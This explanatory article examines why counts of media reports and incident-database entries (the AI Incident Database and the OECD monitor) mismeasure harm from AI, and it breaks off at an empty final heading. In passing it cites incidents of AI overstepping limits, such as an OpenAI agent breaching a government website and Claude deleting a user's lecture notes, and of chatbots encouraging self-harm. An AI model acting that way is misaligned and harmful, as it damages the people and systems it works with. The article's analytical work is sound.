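# Media volume and engagement counts as measures of harm from AI

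## What a count must do to measure harm

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) is doing more harm than before usually rest on counts of news stories about AI failures, entries in databases that collect such stories, users' online complaints, or views and shares of a piece of content. These numbers are easy to obtain, but the harms themselves are hard to count because many happen out of public view and few laws require anyone to report them.

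The most cited figures come from two databases. Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors review them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to pick relevant events out of the news. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, and the AIM reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. Stanford HAI describes a "consistent and sharp increase" in reported incidents.

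When people repeat such figures, they tend to drop the word "reported". Booth (2026) wrote in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, and cited as evidence that AIID reports had grown by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. He also quoted an AIID editor, Daniel Atherton, who attributed part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) presents media reports as a source of insight into how often harm occurs, among other things. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, recount how an informal AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline described deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and included the words "study finds".

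An increase in reports shows an increase in harm if people reported the same share of harms in both periods. Concluding that AI systems have become more dangerous to use also requires that the amount of use stayed the same, but use grew. According to figures gathered in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT alone went from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.

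### Proxies, incidents and rates

A count of reports is a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for something hard to measure. It is valid to the degree that it tracks what its users say it measures. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a paper on measuring social attributes from text, gives the standard social science view that researchers must provide evidence that a measure moves with related quantities and not with irrelevant factors. An incident count should rise when, say, injury records and victim surveys rise, but not merely because newspapers have hired more technology reporters.

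*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill with AI, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test that produced it. Messick named two main threats to validity: a measure can leave out part of what it should cover, and it can respond to something else. Incident counts are open to both, since slow harms rarely become news and press attention alone can raise the total.

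A count also depends on what it treats as one unit. Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused or contributed to harm. The AIID's definition includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's definition requires the event to lead, directly or indirectly, to a harm on a set list, which ranges from injury and disrupted infrastructure to breaches of labour and intellectual-property law. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an AI hazard, so a near miss can be an incident in the AIID but only a hazard in the AIM. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so including hazards would raise the total by 58%.

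Exposure is the number of people, uses or conversations in which a given harm could occur. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and the reporting rate is the share of harms that end up in the count. Prevalence, which surveys usually measure, is the share of a population that has experienced a harm in a stated period. If scammers with cloned voices defraud one person three times in a year, that adds three to the number of harms, but the person counts only once toward the prevalence.

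### One count, three unknowns

Both Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes exposure, harm rate and reporting rate. As an equation:

count = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

This is true by definition. Exposure times harm rate gives the total number of harms, and the reporting rate is the fraction of that total that someone has recorded. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

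growth of count = growth of exposure × growth of harm rate × growth of reporting rate

Knowing only the left-hand side leaves one equation with three unknowns. The AIID's growth by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025 is consistent with use growing by 55% while nothing else changed. It is equally consistent with the number of harms staying the same while journalists and volunteers caught 55% more of them. It is also consistent with use doubling, the reporting rate rising by 50%, and the harm rate falling by almost half.

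An invented example, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, shows how far apart the answers can lie.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (exposure) | 10 million | 30 million | 3 |
| Harms per million users (harm rate) | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Total harms | 500 | 900 | 1.8 |
| Share reported (reporting rate) | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Reports (count) | 10 | 36 | 3.6 |

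The count grows by a factor of 3.6 and total harm by a factor of 1.8, while harm per user falls by 40%. A health service planning for victims needs the growth in total harm, and a person deciding whether to use the product needs the harm per user. Neither can work out the figure they need from the counts of 10 and 36 alone. A count can also fall when harm rises. If the reporting rate had dropped to 1% in year 2, the 900 harms would have produced only 9 reports, even though total harm had nearly doubled.

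The measured rate of harm depends on the unit of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", which for a chatbot could mean users or conversations. If each user has twice as many conversations, and each conversation is as risky as before, harm per user doubles but harm per conversation stays the same. Exposure is easier to measure for self-driving cars, because companies testing them in California have to report their mileage.

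The identity also assumes that every report is genuine and appears once. In its 2001 guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance, the CDC, the US public-health agency, calls the reporting rate "sensitivity" and pairs it with "predictive value positive", the proportion of reported cases that are real. With both terms, the number of entries equals the number of harms times the reporting rate, divided by the predictive value. If only 80% of the entries in year 2 were real, the database would show 45 entries instead of 36. Composite reports, which describe a pattern or many cases at once, lower the count. Some single entries in the AIID cover hundreds of instances of a harm.

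### How a harm becomes an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it appears in a public database. The reporting rate is the product of the shares of harms that pass each filter. The shares in this table are again invented, and the last column shows how many of the 500 harms of year 1 remain after each filter.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes (invented) | Harms left of 500 |
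|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable, and someone notices it | 0.5 | 250 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI as a cause | 0.5 | 125 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 0.8 | 100 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 0.2 | 20 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.5 | 10 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 1 | 10 |

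Multiplying the shares gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.02, the 2% of year 1. Each share is a fraction of the harms that passed the filters above it, so the multiplication is exact even if the filters are not independent. Suppose only the disclosure share doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4, perhaps because lawyers begin filing suits over a kind of harm that families used to keep private. The reporting rate becomes 4%, and the same 500 harms produce 20 reports.

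Counts of infectious disease miss cases in a similar way. *Epidemiology of Campylobacteriosis Reported to the Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network (FoodNet)* lists the steps required before an infection with *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, is counted: the patient has to seek care, the clinician has to order the right test, the laboratory has to find the pathogen, and health departments have to pass the report on. Epidemiologists can check some of these steps against medical records, but nobody has equivalent records for most AI harms.

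Because the filters' pass rates multiply, modest differences at each stage become large ones at the end. If one kind of harm passes each of five filters 80% of the time and another passes each 40% of the time, about 33% of the first kind and 1% of the second reach the database, a ratio of 32 to 1. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of an incident that is very likely to become an entry, in which a US chatbot produces a shocking output that goes viral and the company issues a statement. In their example of one that probably leaves no trace, a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language penalises the residents of certain postcodes, no claimant can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

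A change in how incidents are found can change a count by itself, as the AI Incident Database's own records show. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. The editor explains that reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and some of the events happened in 2025 but were added to the count in 2026 because of his search.

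### Five uses of a count

A count that fails to measure the amount of harm may still be useful for other purposes, and different purposes have different requirements.

The least demanding use of a count is to prove that a kind of harm exists. One case is enough, whatever the reporting rate, provided that it happened and that AI contributed to it. The proof depends on the quality of the evidence for that case, which varies, as the many AIID titles containing "reportedly" or "allegedly" indicate. A count of zero does not prove that a kind of harm is absent. Abraham and colleagues treat a category with no incidents as absence of evidence, and the food-poisoning study makes the same point about passive reporting, where a true zero looks just like missing data.

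A count can also give a minimum for the true number of harms, provided that false allegations and duplicates are removed first. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI harms are so under-reported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably still gives a reasonable minimum. That is probably right for most kinds of harm, but the minimum then depends on a judgement about under-reporting and is no longer guaranteed. The bigger limitation is that a minimum may be far too low to be informative, as when 500 harms produce only 10 reports. Two minimums also cannot establish a trend, because the true number could have fallen even if the minimum rose from 10 to 36.

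To show a trend in total harm, a count needs a stable reporting rate, but not a high one. If 2% of harms are reported in both years, the ratio of the two years' counts equals the ratio of harms. The CDC accepts surveillance with low sensitivity for monitoring trends as long as the sensitivity stays "reasonably constant over time". *The Validity of Self-Initiated, Event-Driven Infectious Disease Reporting in General Population Cohorts* illustrates this with volunteers who were asked to report their own respiratory infections as they occurred. They missed many, but at a steady rate. Correcting for the missed cases raised the weekly curves for 2008 and 2009 but left their shapes much the same.

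Nobody has shown that AI reporting is steady in this way, and there are reasons to doubt it. The CDC guidelines list heightened awareness and changes of method among the things that alter sensitivity. *Global mpox outbreak dynamics during and after the 2024–2026 public health emergency* warns that case counts may have risen after the emergency declaration partly because clinicians were more alert, health services tested more and case definitions widened. By Atherton's own account, awareness of AI has been greatly heightened. Some incidents are also added years late. The AIID batch of mid-2026 includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021, and Stanford HAI notes that the totals for past years keep changing. Even a perfectly stable reporting rate would show only the trend in total harm. Finding the trend in harm per use also requires exposure data, and the two trends can move in opposite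 directions, as Mengesha and colleagues estimate they did for chatbot conversations about self-harm.

Ranking is harder still. Counts can show that one kind of harm is more common than another, or that one company causes more harm than its rivals, only if the reporting rates are equal across the things compared, or are known and can be adjusted for. The funnel makes equal rates unlikely. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents, concludes that the method favours acute and legally visible events over slow ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of AIID entries one at a time, does not capture diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

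The Kosovo search shows how easily a ranking can change. Political influence operations ranked second among the ten themes in that AIID batch, with 25 entries, behind scams with 27. Fourteen of the 25 concern Kosovo, and without them the theme would have 11 entries and tie for sixth. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occurred.

Finally, a count can serve as an early alarm. For this purpose, speed and the proportion of false alarms matter, but completeness hardly does. The CDC guidelines cite a surveillance system for *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, in which the typical case reached health officials 11 days after the first symptoms, long enough for the infection to spread to other people and from them to still others. Abraham and colleagues put the mean reporting delay for 75 self-driving-car incidents in the AIID at 170 days, although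 a few very late entries can raise such a mean. A later CDC framework on detecting outbreaks counts investigating false alarms among the substantial costs of such systems. An alarm is a reason to investigate, and public health investigators often begin by checking whether the reporting has changed.

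## Counting harm from news articles

The AIM is the larger of the two databases behind most published figures. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them, it had about ten times as many entries as the AIID, including hazards. Software selects the AIM's entries using rules that anyone can read, so the count is fast and cheap to produce, and its errors follow from those rules.

### From article to entry

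The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor (AIM) finds news stories. The AIM uses Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters called events. (An OECD blog post gives a much larger figure, over a million stories a day from 150,000 sources.) Event Registry tags each event with the concepts that appear in it, and the AIM retrieves events with tags such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". If a welfare office's software wrongly stops people's payments and no journalist calls the software AI, the AIM may never retrieve the story.

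About 1,000 tagged events arrive each day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each one and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then sort the individual articles in the same way, using their full text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Whether an event is recorded as actual harm can therefore depend on how most of the articles describe it.

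A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It works from three articles, which the software picks from different outlets according to each outlet's ranking in its own country.

The last step is a search for duplicates. The software converts the new summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares two lists *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The o3-mini model then checks whether the new event belongs with any of the ten closest existing entries. If it doesn't, the event becomes a new entry in the database and the month's count goes up by one.

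The OECD gives two different averages for the number of entries added to its *AIM* each day, around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The running total supports the higher figure. It rose from about 18,935 in mid-November 2026 to about 19,438 at the end of the month, or roughly 30 entries a day.

Because so few of the events are relevant, even a small error rate in sorting them can substantially distort the count. Suppose 30 of each day's 1,000 events are incidents or hazards. If the models wrongly accepted 1% of the other 970, they would add about 10 false entries a day, a third as many as the real ones. The OECD's description of the method includes no error rates, and the OECD warns that it does not verify the articles.

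The AIM's method also changed in November 2024, when the current models replaced older machine-learning techniques. The OECD is still reclassifying the earlier records with the current models, so until it finishes, a chart that spans November 2024 partly compares two classifiers. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, a trade-press article from 2025, put the average for that year at about 330 incident reports a month. Thirty entries a day is about 900 a month, but that figure includes hazards and may include reclassified old records, so the two numbers do not show that incidents nearly tripled.

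### One event, several entries

The pipeline runs every day on events one to four days old, and it can add new articles to an event for four days after the event first appeared. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of coverage. It acknowledges that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

The search for duplicates should catch some of these, but later articles about an incident often have a different subject. A death may lead to a lawsuit, then a hearing, a settlement and a magazine feature about similar deaths, and the summaries of these stories may not look much alike. Mengesha and colleagues point out that coverage of a single incident often continues for months or years. When they removed duplicates and composite reports from the 77 AIM entries for 2025 that matched their search on chatbots and self-harm, three cases remained.

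The OECD's *AIM* has an entry from November 2026 whose title is about Australia's decision to set up an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website. The breach happened in June. According to the model's explanation for the label, the new regulator is only a response, but the entry is an incident because the breach itself did harm. The June breach therefore adds one to the total for November, and if the AIM already had an entry for it, it is counted twice.

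Splitting an event into several entries inflates the total. It also distorts the trend if the average number of entries per event changes, and there is no reason to expect that average to stay constant. Suppose 100 events a month produce an average of 1.2 entries each in one year and 1.8 in the next, because more of them end up in court. The monthly count rises from 120 to 180 even though the number of events hasn't changed. Splitting also distorts comparisons between kinds of harm, because a harm that leads to long lawsuits has more chances to be reported than one that victims put up with quietly.

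### Many events in one entry, or none

Composite reports cause both overcounts and undercounts. One AIM entry from late November 2026 covers more than 2,500 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated political content in Brazil's elections, including more than 1,100 deepfakes. Another covers over 1,000 data breaches in South Korea, which the summary attributes to a surge in AI-driven hacking. The summary dates those breaches to 2023, so either the model got the year wrong or the entry describes events from three years earlier. Each of these entries adds one to the count, as does the entry about a Chicago law professor who recovered his lecture notes after Claude deleted them by mistake.

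Other entries describe no harmful event. Of eight entries dated 27 November on the OECD's *AIM* page, four report a warning or a forecast: a safety researcher's prediction of catastrophe by 2027, a JP Morgan estimate that AI could displace 24 million jobs, and two warnings about cyberattacks, one from a Bank of Japan director and one from the head of Germany's financial regulator. The models classed all four as hazards. Only two of the eight were incidents, the composite entries on Brazil and South Korea. This is a tiny sample, and the entries for the day before include more ordinary cases, such as the arrest of a former Australian deputy mayor accused of making child abuse material with AI.

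A banker's speech about a danger is not a hazard in the OECD's sense, but the models seem to misclassify some speeches as hazards. A month with many speeches about AI risk, or with a papal address on AI in warfare (which also has an entry), will therefore look more hazardous. Anyone who wants to count harm should filter out hazards, but the filter leaves composite incidents in place. One of these records a survey in which 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI said their employers had later asked them to come back. This finding about a whole workforce counts the same in the total as a single fraud.

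### A rising count and a falling share

The OECD also publishes a series that seems to contradict the rising count. According to its front page, incidents appear to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". An OECD conference talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (January 2026), reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related events remained stable. The two sources may cover different periods, but on either account the count has grown along with AI news generally.

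The count equals the number of AI news events multiplied by the share of them that are incidents or hazards. The first row of this example is invented, and the second is close to the AIM's recent figures.

| | AI news events a day | Share that are incidents or hazards | Entries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period (invented) | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Later period | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

The number of entries rises by half while their share falls by a quarter. Someone could therefore cite the last column as evidence that AI is getting more harmful, or the column before it as evidence of the opposite.

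Neither column gives a harm rate. The talk calls its measure a "relative incidence rate", but in epidemiology an incidence rate is the number of new cases divided by the population at risk or the time that people spent at risk. The talk's denominator is the number of news events about AI, including product launches, share prices and political arguments. A week of stories about a company's plans to go public lowers the share of incidents without preventing any harm. If millions more people start using chatbots and journalists don't cover it, exposure grows but the denominator doesn't change.

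If newspapers had expanded all their AI coverage in proportion, the number of articles about AI harm would rise, but their share of AI coverage would stay flat. A flat share is therefore a reason to doubt that the rising count reflects growing harm. But the share would also stay flat if AI use, AI news and AI harm had all doubled together. Telling these explanations apart requires data from outside the news.

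The OECD working paper on AIM trends, published in February 2026, also uses shares. It sorts the media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. It finds that some themes take up a growing share, some take up a shrinking share, and some come and go.

These patterns describe what interests the press, and they are easy to misread as trends in harm. When one theme's share of reports grows, the combined share of the others must shrink, even if every theme has more reports than before. If a theme goes from 20 reports out of 100 to 30 out of 300, its share halves even though its reports increase by half. The paper would class it as declining. A regulator deciding where to put staff could easily conclude that the problem was going away, when reports on other themes had only grown faster.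 The OECD is careful to say that certain themes are receiving "comparatively less coverage".

### What newsrooms choose

A harm reaches the news only if a journalist hears about it and an editor thinks it worth printing. Both tend to prefer stories that are new, dramatic and easy to explain, with a victim who is willing to talk. A harm can therefore lose coverage as it becomes common. For example, journalists would report the first court filing with citations invented by a chatbot, but probably not the five-hundredth, except in an article about all of them.

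The choice also depends on where the newsroom is and who reads it. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared English-language coverage in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They began with 921,057 links from GDELT, a database of world news, and kept the 178,172 from established news sites. They could download only 31,252 of these articles because many of the others were behind paywalls or no longer online. GPT-4o found 36,793 negative impacts of AI in 12,385 of the downloaded articles and sorted the impacts into seven categories of risk. On 300 impacts that the researchers had sorted by hand, the model's average F1 score was 0.90 (F1 combines missed cases and false ones, and 1 is perfect).

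The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered three of the seven categories. An article could cover more than one.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
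| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

A count of news stories would put malicious use first in Britain and socioeconomic harm first in South Africa. The harms may differ between the two countries, editors' priorities may differ, or both, and the study has no independent record of harm that could settle the question. Human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance on AI and loss of personal agency, was the least covered category in all six countries, appearing on average in 8.3% of a country's articles. Newspapers would be expected to miss these harms because they are slow and private, but low coverage alone does not prove that they are being missed.

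The comparison of American outlets gives better evidence of selection. Allaham and colleagues grouped 69 US news sites by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, and compared 7,893 of their articles. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-wing sites, 36.7% from left-wing sites and 40.2% from centre-right sites. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing sites and 24.9% from left-wing sites. The sites all covered AI over the same period and mostly for readers in the same country, so differences in how much harm had occurred can explain little of this variation.

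Right-wing and left-wing sites may report different stories about a type of harm even when their percentages match. Under discrimination, right-wing sites wrote about chatbots skewed against conservatives and an image generator that drew America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing sites wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. A combined count measures how often discrimination came up, but it is hard to say what harm it represents.

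The study is limited by its sample, which draws only 5.8% of its US articles (about 460) from right-wing sites and leaves out most of the paywalled press. It also counts articles, whereas the AIM counts events, so ten newspapers covering one arrest should produce a single AIM entry. This protects the AIM from differences in how heavily outlets cover a story, but not from missing events that no outlet covers.

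### Checking the news against police records

To find out what share of events the news misses, researchers need a list of events compiled independently of the news. Hardly any such lists exist for AI harms. Sociologists who study protest have had them for decades, because many cities require the organisers of a demonstration to apply for a permit.

McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996), in *Images of Protest*, took police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 and looked for each demonstration in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the news programmes of three national television networks. These sources covered about 13% of the demonstrations in 1982 and about 7% in 1991. The two best predictors of coverage were a demonstration's size and whether it concerned an issue the media were already following. Existing media attention to the issue seems to have mattered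 more for television coverage in 1991 than in 1982.

The most useful result for anyone counting AI harm is that the number of demonstrations in the news fell between the two years while the number in the records rose. The records list about 1,200 demonstrations in 1982 and about 1,850 in 1991, an increase of roughly half. Multiplying these counts by the shares covered gives around 155 demonstrations in the news in 1982 and 130 in 1991. A researcher using only the news would have concluded that protest in Washington had declined by about a sixth.

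Local papers cover a larger share of events. Oliver and Myers (1999), in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, compared a year of police records from a small American city with its newspapers and found that the papers had covered 32% of 382 public events. The papers were more likely to cover events that were large, involved conflict, took place in central locations or had business sponsors. Earl, Martin and colleagues (2004) reviewed this research in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*. They concluded that whether an event is covered depends on the event itself, the news organisation and the issue, and that the basic facts in published reports, such as when and where a protest took place, are usually fairly accurate. They thought newspaper data were good enough for research if researchers check for these biases and allow for them.

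The percentages for protests should not be applied to AI. Protesters want publicity and gather in public, while a company whose product has hurt someone usually wants to avoid it, and the victim may not know that AI was involved. The news therefore probably covers a smaller share of most kinds of AI harm than it did of protests, perhaps much smaller. For a few kinds, such as deaths caused by driverless cars, coverage may be close to complete. Such a large difference in coverage would make any ranking of harms by news counts unreliable. The Washington figures also give reason to doubt that the share covered stays constant over time.

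### The case for starting with the news

The OECD knows that the AIM is incomplete. Its *AI Incidents*, an overview of its work in this area, explains that the OECD started with press reports because many other incidents are never disclosed, and that incidents in the media and academic publications are probably "only a small subset". NRAT's *ОЕСР* (2026), in which Ukraine's national repository of academic texts summarizes the trends paper, similarly explains that large AI companies track incidents but keep most of the information confidential, so court rulings and media reports must serve as indirect indicators.

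News reports of harm from AI are worth collecting because most kinds of harm would otherwise have no public record. News also has advantages over the specialised sources that do exist. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news have limited coverage of any one topic but include many types of harm and provide a lot of context. Crash filings are more representative, but they cover only vehicles. Journalists are also independent of the companies they write about. Allaham and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which investigative reporters helped expose.

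The OECD sometimes takes this argument too far. In the same overview, it writes that the existing data show "an exponential increase in AI incidents", but the increase is in reported incidents, and much of it could come from a modest change in the share of incidents that get reported.

The OECD plans to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and an open submission form to the AIM's sources. These should bring in cases that no newspaper covered, making the AIM a better record of the kinds of harm that occur. They will also raise the reporting rate, so unless the OECD keeps a separate series for entries from the news, the count will jump when the new sources are added, even if harm has not increased.

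## Counting harm from volunteers' reports and complaints

The AIID relies on people to find incidents, while the OECD uses software. A harm enters the AIID's count only if someone publishes an account of it and a contributor reads that account, recognises an AI incident and submits it. The count therefore depends on everything that affects news coverage, and also on who is looking, where they look and how much time they have.

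### From submission to entry

In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that had allegedly used voice-cloning technology to defraud more than 20,000 people since 2022. A Taiwanese news agency reported the case on 2 September. By mid-November the case was on the front page of the AI Incident Database as Incident 1824.

Somebody has to come across an article before it can be sent in. Most contributors find reports during their ordinary reading, according to correspondence that Mengesha and colleagues describe. Some also set up keyword alerts, run searches, or use language models and Google Translate to follow the press in other languages. They mostly send in news, along with some academic articles, legal filings and social media posts.

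The contributor submits the article through a public web form, and an editor reviews it. The editors' guidance, as described by Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) in *From Incidents to Insights*, requires only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. If the database already has an entry for the event, the editor adds the article to it as another report, and the number of incidents stays the same. If the event is new, the editor opens an entry with a new serial number. Editors can record a danger that has not yet caused harm as an "issue", which Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) compare to the OECD's hazard in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Editors aim to collect widely and then filter for distinct events, so they should reject an article that describes no identifiable event.

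A second volunteer database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), works in much the same way. The public submits material, mostly news, and editors review it. AIAAIC also collects controversies, so its total covers more than harm.

The newest entry on the AIID's front page in mid-November 2026 was Incident 1828, though the exact total may differ slightly from this serial number. Richards and colleagues downloaded 962 incidents in March 2025, so the database has nearly doubled in twenty months. Booth reported in January 2026 that the count for the first ten months of 2025 had passed the total for 2024. Reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022, but reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

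### A few people supply most of the reports

Mengesha and colleagues report 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. The named contributors sent an average of 40 each, but at the time of Richards and colleagues' study, most submitters had sent a single report and a handful had sent hundreds. If that still holds, at least 62 of the 123 sent one report each, and the remaining 61 or fewer sent an average of about 80 or more.

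The top submitters to the AI Incident Database are or were its editors, and the database describes a member of its board as "a leading contributor of incident reports". The people who judge submissions are therefore often the people who went looking for them. This isn't improper, and experienced editors are probably better than most people at recognising incidents, but it makes the count sensitive to individuals. If someone who finds a fifth of a year's incidents takes another job, the next year's count could fall by a fifth with no change in harm.

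The database may already reflect the interests of the individuals who submit reports. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspect that police technology may be prominent in the database partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports about it.

Contributors also determine how many reports each incident has, which makes the count a poor measure of public attention or severity. The 962 incidents had 4,743 reports, about five each, with a range from 1 to 58. The count was originally meant to show how much interest an incident had aroused, but Richards and colleagues found that one prolific submitter often supplies many of an incident's reports. One such submitter described stopping a search when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out. A death that fifty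 newspapers covered in nearly the same words might therefore end up with fewer reports than a minor dispute with many new developments.

The number of reports is still somewhat related to attention. In 48 of the incidents, editors had tagged at least one report as a public response. These incidents had 638 reports in all, or about 13 each, compared with 4.5 each for the rest. The three with the most responses had caused public controversies. Part of the difference in report numbers is automatic, because an incident with more reports has more chances to include a response. Richards and colleagues decided not to use the number of reports as a key factor in their analysis, and anyone ranking incidents should do the same.

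### What counts as one incident

The Taiwanese scam, with 20,000 alleged victims, is one entry. The batch of incidents that Atherton described in August 2026 has at least nine entries for AI errors in individual court cases, mostly invented citations or quotations. A count of incidents therefore gives these errors at least nine times as much weight as the scam. Court cases are easy to tell apart because they have names, dates and public documents.

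Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the AIID's own editors, discuss why this problem is hard to avoid. Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is unclear when the faulty algorithm came into use, and families were still suffering long after the authorities had wrongly accused them of fraud. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one for every family. Other harms happen repeatedly. If a popular chatbot makes the same mistake with thousands of users, each case could count as an incident. The AIID proposes filing such cases as "variants" of a known incident. Harms to society as a whole are the hardest to count because they may be impossible to observe in any one person.

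The choice of unit can greatly change a trend. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm among US users. The model also estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Entries about individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 |
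| Estimated instances of harm | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 |

The other six entries for 2025 were three safety tests and three composite reports. Two of the composite reports account for almost all of the estimated harm, and one of them is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The last row therefore jumps largely because OpenAI published a figure in 2025 that it had not published in 2024.

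Counting only individual cases gives the most consistent unit of the three, but it excludes the entries that come closest to showing how large the problem is.

### Which harms go missing

Volunteers can only submit what someone has written down, so the databases have the same gaps as the news. The filters described earlier remove most slow, private or diffuse harms before a contributor could see them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. All of them reached the public through a third party, such as a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and the study includes no child's own account of what happened.

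Sexualised images of children and sexual exploitation make up 447 of the incidents, a third of the total. Addiction or compulsive use accounts for 79. The researchers also had a category for desensitisation, in which a child gradually stops reacting to disturbing material, but found no incidents of it. That result would be expected whether desensitisation is rare or common, because a child who has slowly become numb to violence has no event to report and may not notice the change. The researchers therefore treat their ranking as a description of public reporting.

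Richards and colleagues listed 16 big technology companies, including OpenAI, Tesla and TikTok, and found at least one of them as developer or deployer in 35% of AIID incidents. Where the same organisation had both developed and deployed the system, the figure was 68%. These companies have many users, so they would account for a large share of harm even if their products were no riskier than anyone else's. They also attract more reporters, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two explanations.

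Many incidents have no known developer, which is another problem with ranking companies. Booth puts the share at more than a third since 2023. Atherton told him that when a deepfake scam spreads on Facebook, reports name Meta, but the tool that made the deepfake usually stays unidentified. Richards and colleagues likewise found that neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of their incidents, and that 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes. The makers of deepfake tools could therefore contribute to much harm and barely appear in a ranking.

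Editors have done more to close the gap in language than any other. Richards and colleagues described the AIID's reports as almost exclusively English. In early 2026 Atherton began concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe. He found scam videos and advertisements from Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Kosovo, many of them for medical products. Some were years old, including a 2023 scam video that used the likeness of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. His later search of the Kosovo press produced at least a tenth of the following batch. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, so similar searches in larger countries would probably turn up many more incidents, although Kosovo was unusual in that it was holding elections. Until someone does those searches, a table of incidents by country will mostly show where contributors have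 looked.

### When victims report for themselves

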